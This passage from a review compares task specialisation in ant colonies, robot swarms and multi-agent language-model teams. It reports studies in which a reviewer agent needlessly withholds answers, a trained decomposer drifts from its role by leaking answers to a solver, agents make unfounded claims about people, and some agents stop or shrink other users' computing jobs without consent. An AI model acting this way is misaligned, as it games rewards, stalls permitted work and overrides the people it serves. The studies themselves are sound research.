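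Ferrante and colleagues first tested every mix of three hand-written strategies. Droppers stayed at the top and sent items down, collectors took items from the bottom of the slope to the nest, and generalists made the whole journey. The best team on the slope had two droppers and two collectors, while the best team on flat ground had four generalists.

They then started again with simple actions, such as moving towards a light or picking up an item, and used mutation and selection to combine these into rules over 2,000 generations. All four robots in a team had the same rules, and selection depended only on how many items the team brought home. In 13 of 22 runs, the robots ended up moving most items in two stages, with one robot dropping an item and another collecting it. No run on flat ground produced this result.

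| Simulated team of four | Average number of items brought home in 5,000 seconds |
|---|---|
| Flat ground, four hand-written generalists | 120 |
| Slope, two hand-written droppers and two collectors | 144 |
| Slope, best evolved rules, shared by all four robots | 135 |

The evolved specialists didn't have fixed jobs. In one example, most robots began as droppers, and some moved down as items piled up at the bottom. A robot that found items there carried them home, while one that found none continued up the slope. The pile therefore acted as a stigmergic signal that the team needed more collectors. Some of the best rules included a memory that could have worked like a response threshold, but none used it that way.

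The difference between 144 and 135 items narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so fixed jobs may have had a slight advantage. Fixed jobs would have been easiest to assign correctly here because the supply of items never ran out. The evolved rules also worked in larger teams. In an arena five times as large, teams of 20 using the eight best sets of rules collected about 4.4 times as much as teams of four.

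Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task in *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*. They evolved small neural networks to control simulated robots, then compared pairs of generalists with pairs made up of one dropper and one collector, running each pair ten times. The generalists brought home more items.

A specialist pair had to find and grip each item twice, and a poor collector could waste a good dropper's work. Each specialist had also evolved alone, so it sometimes behaved unpredictably when it strayed into its partner's area. Ferrante and colleagues had instead selected whole teams, which favours droppers and collectors that work well together.

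Leopardi and colleagues intended to give both approaches the same limited resources, but the generalists arguably had more. Each candidate generalist worked for four simulated minutes per test, and each candidate specialist for one. Evolving a generalist took about ten days of computing, while evolving a dropper and a collector took about four days in total. They also ran evolution only three times for each type of robot. Their result shows that specialists can be hard to develop, but not that generalists would still win if both were developed as much as they needed.

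### Robots with different bodies

The closest machine equivalent of morphological castes is a team of robots with different hardware. Hardware can limit a robot's tasks more than caste limits an insect's. *Pheidole* majors can nurse when minors are scarce, but a wheeled robot can't replace an aerial drone even when the team needs one.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) measures the value of differences between agents by subtracting the best score of a uniform team from the best score of a mixed one. Here, a uniform team is one whose members all divide their effort between tasks in the same way.

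Suppose two robots have two jobs to do, each of which needs one robot's full attention. If both robots divide their effort in the same way, they finish at most one job. If they take different jobs, they finish both, so the gain from diversity is one job. There would be no gain if the score depended only on the total effort spent on both jobs.

Identical robots can get all of this gain by behaving differently from one another, as Nouyan's did. Different hardware is worth having only if it adds something more, which it might when no single body is good at every job. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a survey, describes mixed teams of drones that tracked a chemical plume better than uniform teams. The fast drones formed an outer layer, and the slow ones worked inwards.

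Giving robots different hardware can also save money when only a few of them need an expensive part. Suppose a basic robot costs 10 units, a gripper another 10 and a good search sensor 30. A team needs eight robots to carry things and two to search. In the table, each robot is assumed to have a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others.

| Team | Total cost | Chance that every robot able to search fails |
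|---|---|---|
| Ten robots with grippers and sensors | 500 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Eight with grippers, two with sensors | 240 | 1 in 100 |
| Eight with grippers, three with sensors | 280 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding one spare searcher makes the mixed team much safer, and the team still costs far less than the uniform one. Momen (2011) similarly advises in *Design and Modelling of Decentralised Task Allocation Mechanisms* that each type of robot in a mixed swarm should ideally have many spare members. But in an emergency, all ten robots in the uniform team could carry things, compared with at most eight in a mixed team. The uniform team is also safer if demand is hard to predict, or if a fault might affect every robot of one type at once.

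Mixed teams are also harder to organise. According to *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026), the performance of a team of uniform robots depends only on how many robots it has, while the performance of a mixed team also depends on the robots' abilities and on which robots are grouped together. Moving the right number of robots to a job is therefore not enough for a mixed team.

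Differences between robots can also interfere with a program they share. *DC-Ada* (2026) tested several control methods on teams whose robots had different sensors. In a warehouse task, most methods did slightly worse as the differences grew. Putting the sensor readings on a common scale gave the best results throughout, so some of the loss seems to come from software designed for robots that all sense the world in the same way.

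Hunt suggests matching each robot's behaviour to its body. A large robot with expensive sensors would be cautious, because it is costly to lose, and a small, cheap one would take more risks. The designer would set how boldness is distributed across the swarm, and could let a robot become more cautious as its battery ran down. This is a proposal, not an experimental result, and Hunt expects designers to test and revise their initial settings before deploying the robots.

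## Assigned and self-chosen roles in teams of language-model agents

Unlike robots, language-model agents have no bodies that limit which jobs they can do. The same model can plan a program in one call and test it in the next, and in many teams one model fills every role. A role may be only a paragraph in the agent's prompt, unless the designer also gives each agent different tools, permissions or training.

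Two early systems for writing software, ChatDev and MetaGPT, copied the organisation of human companies. According to *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), ChatDev gave agents fixed engineering roles and passed the work from one to the next in stages, while MetaGPT turned a company's standard operating procedures into rules for how agents communicate. The approach is still common, and a survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gives manager, worker and critic as a typical set of roles.

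Assigned roles can reduce how much each agent has to read. An agent that only writes tests can read the requirements and the code and skip the rest of the team's discussion. This saves computing time and may also prevent mistakes, because models tend to make less use of information in the middle of long inputs. Roles can also make it easier to limit permissions. An agent that reads web pages, some of which may contain malicious instructions, doesn't need access to the company's bank account.

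*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) describes systems in which one agent splits a hard question into simpler ones and others answer them. People can then inspect the work at each handover, several agents can work at once, and cheaper models can do the simpler parts. But these benefits depend on the agents keeping to their roles, and every extra agent adds model calls and messages for the others to read.

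### Three agents with and without roles

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested the effect of role prompts while keeping the rest of the team the same. Each team had three agents, all running the same model and taking turns in a fixed order. In one version, a planner broke the problem down, an executor solved it, and a reviewer criticised the answer and decided whether to submit it. In the other, all three agents received the same prompt to continue the work and give their current best answer.

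A team had up to six cycles, and each agent took one turn per cycle. If the third agent approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator, a separate model call with access to the correct solution. The evaluator either passed the answer, which ended the attempt, or failed it and sent back a hint. Both versions had the same limit on model calls and the same access to the evaluator. The problems came from competition mathematics and college science, and the models were Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3.

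The role prompts produced specialists. On the mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles with roles, compared with at least 88% without them. Most of this difference came from the planner, whose role prompt told it not to give an answer. The prompt shared by the agents without roles asked each of them for an answer, which explains part of the difference.

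But the specialists' first submitted answers were no better. Accuracy was about the same with and without roles for Gemma and Llama, and gpt-oss did five percentage points better without them. This fits the earlier comparison between specialists and generalists, because when one model plays every part, the specialist is no more skilled than the generalist, and the generalist loses almost no time changing jobs.

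Teams with and without roles differed much more after a wrong first answer. With Gemma on the mathematics problems, teams without roles corrected 61% of their wrong first answers, while teams with roles corrected 22%. Final accuracy was 92% without roles and 85% with them. Teams without roles also corrected their wrong first answers more often in the other four combinations of model and subject.

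### The power to withhold an answer

The reviewer seems to have caused much of this gap by refusing to submit. After a wrong first answer, Gemma teams with roles averaged 1.27 submissions in all, against 3.20 for teams without roles. In 84 of the 316 attempts that began with a wrong answer, the reviewer never approved anything, so the team got no feedback and the researchers graded its last answer when the cycles ran out.

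The prompt told the reviewer not to approve an answer in a cycle that had just received a failing verdict, but this rule covered only 19% of its refusals. More than half came before the team had submitted anything. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent told to criticise will look for flaws.

To test this explanation, they left the role prompts unchanged but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. They ran this version once, with Gemma on 400 mathematics problems.

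| Team | Wrong first answers later corrected | Average verdicts after a wrong first answer, including the first | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, reviewer decides when to submit | 18 of 91 (0.198) | 1.44 | 0.818 |
| Roles, answer submitted every cycle | 57 of 93 (0.613) | 4.20 | 0.910 |
| No roles | 45 of 82 (0.549) | 3.34 | 0.908 |

The change was in a decision right, the power to decide whether the team would submit its answer and get a verdict. The instructions dividing the labour stayed the same, with the planner still planning and the executor still solving the problem. A role prompt can give an agent such a power along with a job, and a designer who looks only at how the work is shared could easily miss it. Harvester ant patrollers have a similar influence, because foragers wait in the nest until the patrollers return, but measuring how much patrolling they do would not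 reveal that influence.

More verdicts help a team recover from failure even if it is no better at using each one. Across all five combinations of model and subject, second, third and fourth submissions passed 27%, 8% and 11% of the time with roles, and 22%, 13% and 9% without. At the rates for teams without roles, a team that gets one more verdict after its first failure would recover 22% of the time, and a team that can get up to three more would recover about 38% of the time (1 − 0.776 × 0.873 × 0.911).

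Yang and colleagues also compared the teams after cutting off each attempt by the team without roles at the number of verdicts the team with roles had received on the same problem. The gap in recovery almost disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the forced submissions, because in about half of the 998 pairs the team with roles had received only one verdict, so neither team had a chance to recover and the pair had to tie.

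The forced-submission experiment covered one model and one kind of problem. A wrong answer also did little harm, because it used up only one of six cycles and brought back a useful hint from an evaluator that had the solution. A cautious reviewer might be worth having if submitting an answer meant sending a report to a client or running code on live accounts.

The experiment also shows that a test of roles can easily mislead, because deleting a role prompt can accidentally delete information the agent received with it. In an earlier version, the identical prompts left out the evaluator's verdicts and hints, and Gemma teams without roles corrected only 5% of their wrong first answers, which made roles look essential. When the researchers added the feedback and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 61%.

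### Roles built into the message format

In another version of the experiment, the message format enforced the roles. The planner's messages had no field for a final answer, and the reviewer could accept or reject the executor's answer but not write its own. The planner stopped giving answers. But it could still work out the solution, and a model that judged a sample of first cycles found no real division of labour in 7 to 19% of them.

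The stricter format also made reviewers more likely to approve, and Llama teams' recovery rate rose from 1% to 14%. But between 8% and 17% of attempts never finished because the agents kept sending messages that broke the format. When those attempts were counted as failures, final accuracy fell by about two percentage points for Gemma and did not clearly change for the other two models. Excluding the unfinished attempts would have made the format appear to help all three.

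This version also partly tests whether focused context helps, and the results suggest that giving an agent less to read is not always an advantage. The executor saw the problem and the plan but not the team's earlier discussion. When Yang and colleagues restored the discussion, Gemma's final accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points, mostly because fewer attempts broke down, while gpt-oss showed no clear change.

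### When training erodes a role

The models in these teams did not learn during the experiment. If developers train a team and reward only its final answer, the agents can gradually stop doing the jobs their prompts describe. Cao and colleagues call this role drift.

One of their systems had a "decomposer" that split a question into simpler ones and a much smaller "solver" that answered them. The decomposer could see passages containing the relevant facts, but it was prompted to leave the answering to the solver. If the question was where a film's director was born, a decomposer that drifted from its role might name the town in the sub-question, so the solver only had to copy it. During training, the share of sub-questions that contained the correct answer rose from 14% to 60%, while the system's accuracy rose from 24% to 55%.

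To hold the decomposer to its role, Cao and colleagues measured how the role prompt changed the probability of each possible next word:

*u* = ln(*p* with the role prompt / *p* with a neutral prompt).

If the role prompt makes a word twice as likely, *u* is about 0.69. Training penalised the model when the values of *u* for its most likely next words moved away from their original pattern. The model's overall choice of words could still change, as long as the role prompt still made the same words more likely by similar amounts.

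After training with this penalty, only 14% of sub-questions contained the answer, and accuracy rose only to 30%. On average over three training runs, 86% of the original gain disappeared. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from the decomposer doing the solver's job.

The leaked answers support that conclusion, but the exact share is uncertain. The penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning, and accuracy varied with the penalty's strength. The researchers deliberately chose a very weak solver, which increased the decomposer's reward for giving away the answer.

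In their other system, a "reader" was supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a passage that a search program had found. To test whether it used the passage, the researchers swapped in one that implied the opposite answer. Before training, the reader gave the answer implied by the new passage 86% of the time. After training, this fell to 54%, barely above the 51% expected if it made no use of the passage. Its accuracy on the original questions had improved because it was relying more on facts already stored in the model.

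Here, keeping the reader to its role reduced accuracy less. With the penalty, the reader followed the altered passage 87% of the time, and its accuracy on the original questions was 38% instead of 45%. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, the lightest penalty improved both measures. Holding an agent to its role therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, especially when the shortcut is unreliable.

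Ferrante's simulated robots also evolved under a reward for the team's total output, but it didn't matter which robot did which job. Dividing work between a search program and a reader, however, has a purpose beyond the score. It lets someone update the documents when facts change, which helps only if the reader uses them. Designers who care about such a division need to test for it directly.

### A team against a single agent

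An extra agent uses computing that a single agent could have used instead. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. The same small model filled every role. An automated search improved the prompts by testing revisions, with the same limit on model calls for the single agent and the team.

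The team and the single agent each attempted 134 household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away, in a simulated home described in text. The team completed 103 (76.9%) and the single agent 101 (75.4%), a difference that could easily be chance. A single agent whose prompt had not been improved completed 88.

The "equal inference cost" in the title applies only to the search for better prompts. During the test, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0, so the team gained no clear advantage even with 1.8 times as many calls. The critic changed the executor's chosen action in 41% of the cases where it intervened, but these changes brought no detectable improvement.

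The equal search budget may have held the team back, because each role got only a third of it, and the search never found useful new prompts for the planner or the critic. Leopardi's specialist robots had a similar handicap. But when Dylan and colleagues gave the team two to three times as many search calls, the team and the single agent tied at 0.739. On a shopping task, the team scored lower than the single agent, though again the difference could have been due to chance.

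Yang and colleagues also compared the teams with single agents on the mathematics problems, with the same cap on calls. Gemma was right 86.9% of the time alone and 84.6% in a team with roles. Gpt-oss scored 79.0% alone and 80.3% in a team with roles, which is too close to tell apart. Gemma teams without roles that received the evaluator's feedback reached 92.1%, which suggests that a team can beat a single agent when it uses feedback well. But the single-agent results came from earlier runs, and single agents made only about half as many calls as the teams with roles.

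These results apply to teams whose agents all run the same model and can see much the same information. A critic that runs a different model, or a tester that can run the code, could contribute something the executor lacks.

### Letting agents choose their roles

Dochkina argues that fixed roles impose a human limitation on language-model agents. People need retraining to change jobs, but an agent can switch from designing software to analysing a budget at once. If one model can do every job, fixing its role in advance reduces flexibility without adding skill.

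Her main experiments compared four protocols, or sets of rules for organising a team. The table shows their scores in a pilot with eight agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1-mini.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to the others, which then work at the same time | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order; each reads the work finished so far, then chooses a role or sits out | 0.724 |
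| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, read one another's announcements, then decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | Agents read which roles were taken in past tasks, then all decide at once | 0.503 |

Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared. Dochkina's other main result, that Sequential scored 14% higher than Coordinator, comes from a later experiment with 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator scored 0.767. The advantage was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

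Agents chose their own roles in three of the four protocols, but two of those did worse than the coordinator, so choice alone was evidently not enough to outperform it. In the Shared protocol, agents couldn't see what the others were choosing, so several could take the same role while another went unfilled. If eight agents each picked one of eight roles at random, they would fill about 5.3 roles on average (8 × [1 − (7/8)⁸]). Agents choosing in turn could fill all eight if each took a role that was still open.

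The Sequential protocol is a form of stigmergy in which finished work is the trace. It also resembles the case in Radeva's model where workers can tell which tasks need help. The protocol is slow because 16 agents working in turn need 16 rounds, while a coordinator's team can do most of its work in parallel.

Agents in the Sequential protocol chose their own roles, but they could also correct and build on earlier work, which the coordinator's agents could not do because they worked at the same time. The 14% advantage could come from either difference or both. None of the four protocols assigned roles to agents that worked in a fixed order and saw earlier work, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

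The scores also came from a language model acting as judge. It rated each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. The gap between 0.875 and 0.767 is therefore about 1.7 points out of 16. Dochkina warns that such judges may favour longer answers, which could help a protocol in which each agent adds to the previous agent's work. The tasks were invented for the experiment, and no human checked the scores. Yang and colleagues' mathematics problems, by contrast, had known answers.

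### How capable the model has to be

Dochkina also concludes that weaker models do better with fixed roles. In a separate comparison with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents organised themselves freely and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 when agents organised themselves and 0.574 with fixed roles. Claude agents chose to sit out 8.6% of the time, against 0.8% for GLM-5, which Dochkina takes as a sign that Claude was better at judging when it had something useful to add.

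Choosing a role well plausibly takes ability, because an agent has to work out what is missing and whether it can supply it. But the evidence for a general threshold is weak, since it comes from two models and fairly small differences, and GLM-5 gained 12.2% from the Sequential protocol. GPT-4.1-mini also did best with that protocol. A weaker model may therefore be able to choose its own role if it can see finished work, but struggle in a looser arrangement.

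The agents that chose their roles freely tended to take new ones with each new task rather than settle into lasting specialities. Teams of eight used 5,006 different role names across the experiments. In biological terms, these teams had task allocation but very little division of labour.

### Mixed models and copies

Lasting differences are more likely when the agents run different models. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put language models into group chats to plan projects such as a food delivery app. The prompt gave each agent a neutral name and a list of the other agents, but no role. Two other models labelled behaviours in the messages, such as taking the lead, agreeing and adding technical detail.

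El Kandoussi compared the agents' profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of Llama 3.3 copies. The copies differed much less, whereas clonal raider ants, which have nearly identical genes, become more distinct from one another in larger groups. The experiment used copies of only one model, however, and copies of other models might have varied more.

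The differences also depended on the setting. Similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.77 when the agents saw one another's real model names, and to 0.89 when the prompt was empty. Agents working alone showed almost none of the social behaviours, so the profiles were not simply fixed habits of each model.

One model in the mixed groups had been withdrawn from service and returned an error message whenever it was called. In 21 conversations, El Kandoussi found 13 clear responses to this failure. In eight of them, other agents only noted that the model was missing. In two they took over its work, and in three they divided the work again. This is limited backup, given that the model failed in every conversation.

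El Kandoussi did not measure how good the plans were, so the results suggest only a way to get varied behaviour. An agent can have a distinct style of conversation, such as often taking the lead, without doing a separate job or helping the team.

### One rule for 64 agents

In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made their agents interchangeable by training one model to make decisions, using it for every agent and assigning no roles. Each agent saw its own information and short messages from its neighbours, but not the size of the team or a transcript of the whole conversation. At each step, it chose an action and could also send a message or change an earlier commitment.

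Each message recorded how new a claim was, how much evidence supported or contradicted it, and how much longer the message would last. Each time an agent passed a message on, its remaining lifetime got shorter, so old messages disappeared, as unused ant trails do.

Zou and colleagues tested Waggle on problems in which each agent had only part of the information needed for the answer. The table shows the share of problems solved by Waggle and by three of the ten systems it was compared with.

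| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3% | 79.0% | 58.2% |
| Small agents trained on a stronger model's records | 79.0% | 69.0% | 43.7% |
| A hand-written rule shared by all agents | 77.6% | 69.7% | 15.0% |
| Messages with no lasting record | 74.7% | 67.0% | 14.3% |

With 64 agents, Waggle solved 58.2% of the problems, while the hand-written rule and the messages with no lasting record each solved about 15%. With 16 agents, those two methods had been only about 10 percentage points behind Waggle. Three more elaborate systems also solved between 14 and 16% with 64 agents, and two of them had done no better with 16. Waggle's lead over the strongest rival, which had also learned from a more capable model, was smaller but still substantial, at 14.5 percentage points with 64 agents. These results show that dozens of agents can coordinate without a manager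 or assigned roles.

Waggle still relied on a fixed program to check the agents' messages, delete expired ones and stop agents from overstating evidence they had received from others. When the part that handled conflicting evidence was removed, the agents could no longer recover from an early mistake. The researchers didn't test a team with assigned roles under the same limits on information, so the results don't show that assigned roles would have worked less well.

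Zou and colleagues also prove that interchangeable agents will all make the same choice if they follow the same rule, without randomness, in identical situations. They can't pick a single leader, for instance, until something sets one of them apart. In the problems above, the agents held different information, so the same rule could lead them to act differently.

### Cleaners and eaters

Sometimes different information is not enough. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained teams of seven agents on a game called Cleanup. Eating apples earns points, but apples grow only while a nearby river is kept fairly clean, and cleaning it earns no points. All seven shared one score, the total number of apples eaten.

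The agents ran the same small model, but each had its own extra weights, which training could adjust separately. At each decision, an agent chose from a list of actions, such as eating a nearby apple or cleaning a patch of dirt. Without any role labels, the trained team split into three eaters, three cleaners that ate nothing, and one agent that hardly moved. The researchers checked this split in only one training run.

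Teams with separate weights ate an average of 93.25 apples per game, compared with 0.10 when all the agents shared one set of extra weights. Mao and Perrault explain that training pulled the shared weights towards both jobs at once. The shared-weight team occasionally did well for a while, then lost the ability. This comparison also used one training run per arrangement, but the gap was large.

Agents with separate weights divided the labour only when the game required it. In a cooking game where either of two agents could make soup alone, one did most of the work and the other spent 72% of its decisions waiting. When the kitchen layout forced them to pass ingredients to each other, they delivered an average of 7.57 soups together and none alone. In a game where all seven agents could pick apples, agents with shared weights did nearly as well as those with separate ones.

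The agents in Cleanup developed their roles in training, without anyone assigning them, so one was already a cleaner and another an eater when the game began. They are more like ants whose thresholds change with practice than like Dochkina's agents, which picked a role after reading the finished work. They may also share a risk with other kinds of specialists, which is that the eaters might not take over if the cleaners were removed. Mao and Perrault did not test this.

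### Which conditions favour which arrangement

These experiments are hard to rank against one another because they kept different things the same.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What differed | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Model, order of turns, limit on calls, access to feedback | Role prompts or identical prompts | Correct answers |
| Cao and colleagues | Models, role prompts, reward for correct answers | Whether training also penalised drift | Correct answers and keeping to the role |
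| Dylan and colleagues | Model, tasks, calls spent improving prompts | Three roles or one agent | Tasks completed |
| Dochkina | Model, tasks, number of agents | Who chose the roles and what agents could see | Scores from a model judge |
| El Kandoussi | Short prompt, project to plan | Different models or copies of one | Behaviour in conversation |
| Zou and colleagues | Problems, number of agents, grading | How agents made decisions and, for some rivals, how they communicated | Problems solved |
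| Mao and Perrault | Model, menu of actions, shared score | Separate or shared extra weights | Apples eaten |

None of these studies compared assigned with self-chosen roles while giving agents the same information. Yang and colleagues come closest, but their three agents, given identical prompts, mostly solved the whole problem instead of choosing different jobs. A direct test could use Dochkina's fixed order, let every agent read the finished work, and set problems with known answers. Half the teams would be assigned roles and the other half would choose their own.

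Until someone runs that test, the case for assigned roles is strongest when keeping the roles separate is valuable in itself. A company may need a record of who approved a payment, or answers based only on its current documents. Roles also make sense when agents differ in their tools, information or models, because each can then contribute something the others can't. Designers should enforce important limits through permissions or message formats where they can, and check whether agents still keep to their roles after training.

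Self-chosen roles look more promising when the mix of work is hard to predict and agents can see what others have finished. The models need to be good enough to notice gaps, and the team needs time for at least some agents to work in turn. If many agents must act at once, they need another way to avoid duplicating work, such as Waggle's short-lived messages. If one model can handle a problem alone, it is sensible to start with a single agent, because a team of copies may cost more without doing better.

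A designer can also let agents choose their own work but restrict which of them can act on the results. For example, agents might freely choose which part of a program to write or test, while only one of them has permission to release it to customers. Submitting the program to an automatic test needs less restriction, because a failed test does little harm and shows the team what to fix. The forced-submission experiment suggests letting the team submit to such tests often, even if a reviewer still has doubts.

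## Where the comparison between colonies and AI systems breaks down

Comparing a colony with a team of AI agents means deciding which parts of each correspond, and some of these pairs match much better than others.

| In a colony | In an AI system | What carries over | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Robot hardware or model weights | Both limit what a worker can do at all | Each ant has its own body, but any number of agents can run on one set of weights |
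| Development | Training | Both create lasting biases before the work begins | Every ant develops separately and only once; a developer can retrain a model and copy the result |
| Response threshold | Prompt, or a routing rule that sends jobs to agents | Both affect how readily a worker takes up a job | A threshold gives a graded response to one stimulus; the effect of a prompt depends on the model and on the rest of its input |
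| Stimulus | Task queue | Both can show that work needs doing, and both shrink as workers do it | Hunger grows if nobody feeds the larvae; a queue holds only the jobs that somebody has entered |
| Contact | Message | Both let one worker affect another without a manager | A touch reaches the other ant at once; a message can wait unread |

A model's weights do not correspond neatly to an insect's body, because they also hold what the model has learned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by its model, its role prompt, its tools, the other agents it can reach and the tasks it starts with. Of these, only the model and perhaps the tools resemble a body. A colony has no equivalent of the starting tasks, because no ant assigns work.

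In the threshold model, equal stimuli produce equal chances of acting, but a designer can't predict an AI agent's readiness to act from its prompt in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent one computing job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report ran two rounds behind and still listed it as down. None of the agents tried A when they had so far used only server B. After the researchers added 69 words explaining that A could recover, agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A 99% of the time if the report had a long layout with a separate time for each server, but only 1% of the time if it gave the same capacities in a compact layout.

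Messages have a different weakness, which is that an agent may be sent one but not have it in its input when it acts. In one setting in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different person, and the group had to place one food order or book one trip. One person made a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. In 94 to 99% of completed team episodes, the agent that placed the order had been sent this request or served the person who made it. Yet the request was in that agent's input when it ordered in only 47 to 67% of episodes. The group honoured the request much less often when it was missing from the input.

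An ant's scent is also hard to fake because it comes from the ant's work. A harvester ant forager, for example, gets its scent from time in the sun. But an AI agent can write anything, and Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made unfounded claims about people in 58% of team episodes with Claude Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 judged which claims were unfounded in both sets of episodes, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

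### What a new prompt can change

A prompt can change in the middle of a job, unlike an ant's body or a model's weights. Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar by moving routine appointments. Success meant booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking the patient whose appointment was moved. Three extra instructions, including one to book before ending the call, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%.

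New instructions do not always work so well. House rules against overriding other people's choices improved the food orders and bookings, but agents kept overriding those choices.

A quick change can also cause trouble if every agent makes it at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose daily between two identical roads. Travel took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all took one road. Each day, a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers might switch to it. About 96% of the agents avoided that road and took the other, and the typical journey took 95 minutes.

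In some runs, the researchers replaced this message with plain travel times after 30 rounds. In the next round, 86 to 98% of the agents changed roads, so journeys still took 94 to 100 minutes. The average fell to about 70 minutes over the following rounds. A honey bee colony that loses its foragers reacts far more slowly, but its young bees mature at different speeds, so they don't all leave the brood at the same time.

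### Shared genes and shared goals

Kinship helps explain why worker ants cooperate. In kin selection, a gene spreads through its effects on relatives that carry copies of it. By the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping can spread if

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the helper's loss in offspring, *b* is the relative's gain, and *r* is their relatedness, the chance that the relative carries a copy of a given gene in the helper.

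Relatedness is unusual in ants, bees and wasps because, as *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains, their unfertilised eggs become males and their fertilised eggs become females. A male therefore has only one set of genes, and he passes all of it to every daughter. If a queen has mated only once, her workers are full sisters. Any gene in a worker is equally likely to have come from her father or her mother. A sister certainly has the same gene if it came from the father, and has a one-half chance of having it if it came from the mother. Relatedness between full sisters is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, compared with 0.5 between a mother and her daughter.

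If the queen mates with *n* males that father equal numbers of workers, two workers have a 1 in *n* chance of sharing a father, and their average relatedness falls to ¼ + 1/(2*n*). Honey bee queens mate with 15 to 20 males on average, according to *Genotypic trade-off between appetitive and aversive capacities in honeybees*.

| Queen's mates | A worker's relatedness to another worker | To another worker's son | To the queen's son |
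|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5 in every row, so workers that can lay male eggs would pass on more of their genes through sons than through brothers. This creates a conflict of interest within the colony, which can lead to open fighting late in the life of a bumblebee colony. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* lists egg eating, attacks and the killing of the queen.

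Workers in many species police one another by attacking nestmates whose ovaries are active or by eating their eggs. One explanation, shown in the table, is that when the queen has more than two mates, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so she gains by stopping her nestmates from laying. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this explanation with genetic data from 50 species and found no link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those species workers produced fewer than 10% of the males.

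Hammond and Keller conclude that policing also protects the colony's output, since a worker that lays eggs and fights over rank has less time to forage. Their comparison did not measure this loss of output, and it could have missed a small effect of relatedness. Policing sometimes fails. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports that workers were the mothers of 12 of 18 males in one colony whose queen had mated with several males.

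The aims of AI agents come from training and instructions, not from relatedness. Having the same weights, which you might think of as a relatedness of 1, doesn't make two copies of a model value each other's success. Copies that serve different users can have opposing aims, and unrelated models can have the same aim if somebody gives them the same instructions.

Paliskara and colleagues saw such opposition when agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without their agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Each team ran on one model, so the teams were equally uniform, and the differences in conduct must come from the models.

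Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. Policing in insect colonies can likewise help the group at the expense of some members. But a person who suddenly loses their job has reason to complain even if the group does better.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Clonal raider ants behave differently from one another despite having almost the same genes, but many other colonies are genetically varied. Honey bees with different fathers start fanning at different temperatures, according to *Genotypic Influence on Aversive Conditioning in Honeybees*, so the colony's response to heat builds up gradually. It is less clear that queens evolved to mate with many males for this reason. In the simulations in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, more matings did not help specialists evolve.

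Copies of a model have much less to set them apart, and they tend to be wrong about the same things. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the average of *N* answers is only as reliable as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between answers from the same model on estimation tasks. Five copies were therefore worth between 1.04 and 1.32 independent agents. At a correlation of 0.70, even an unlimited number of copies would be worth only 1.4.

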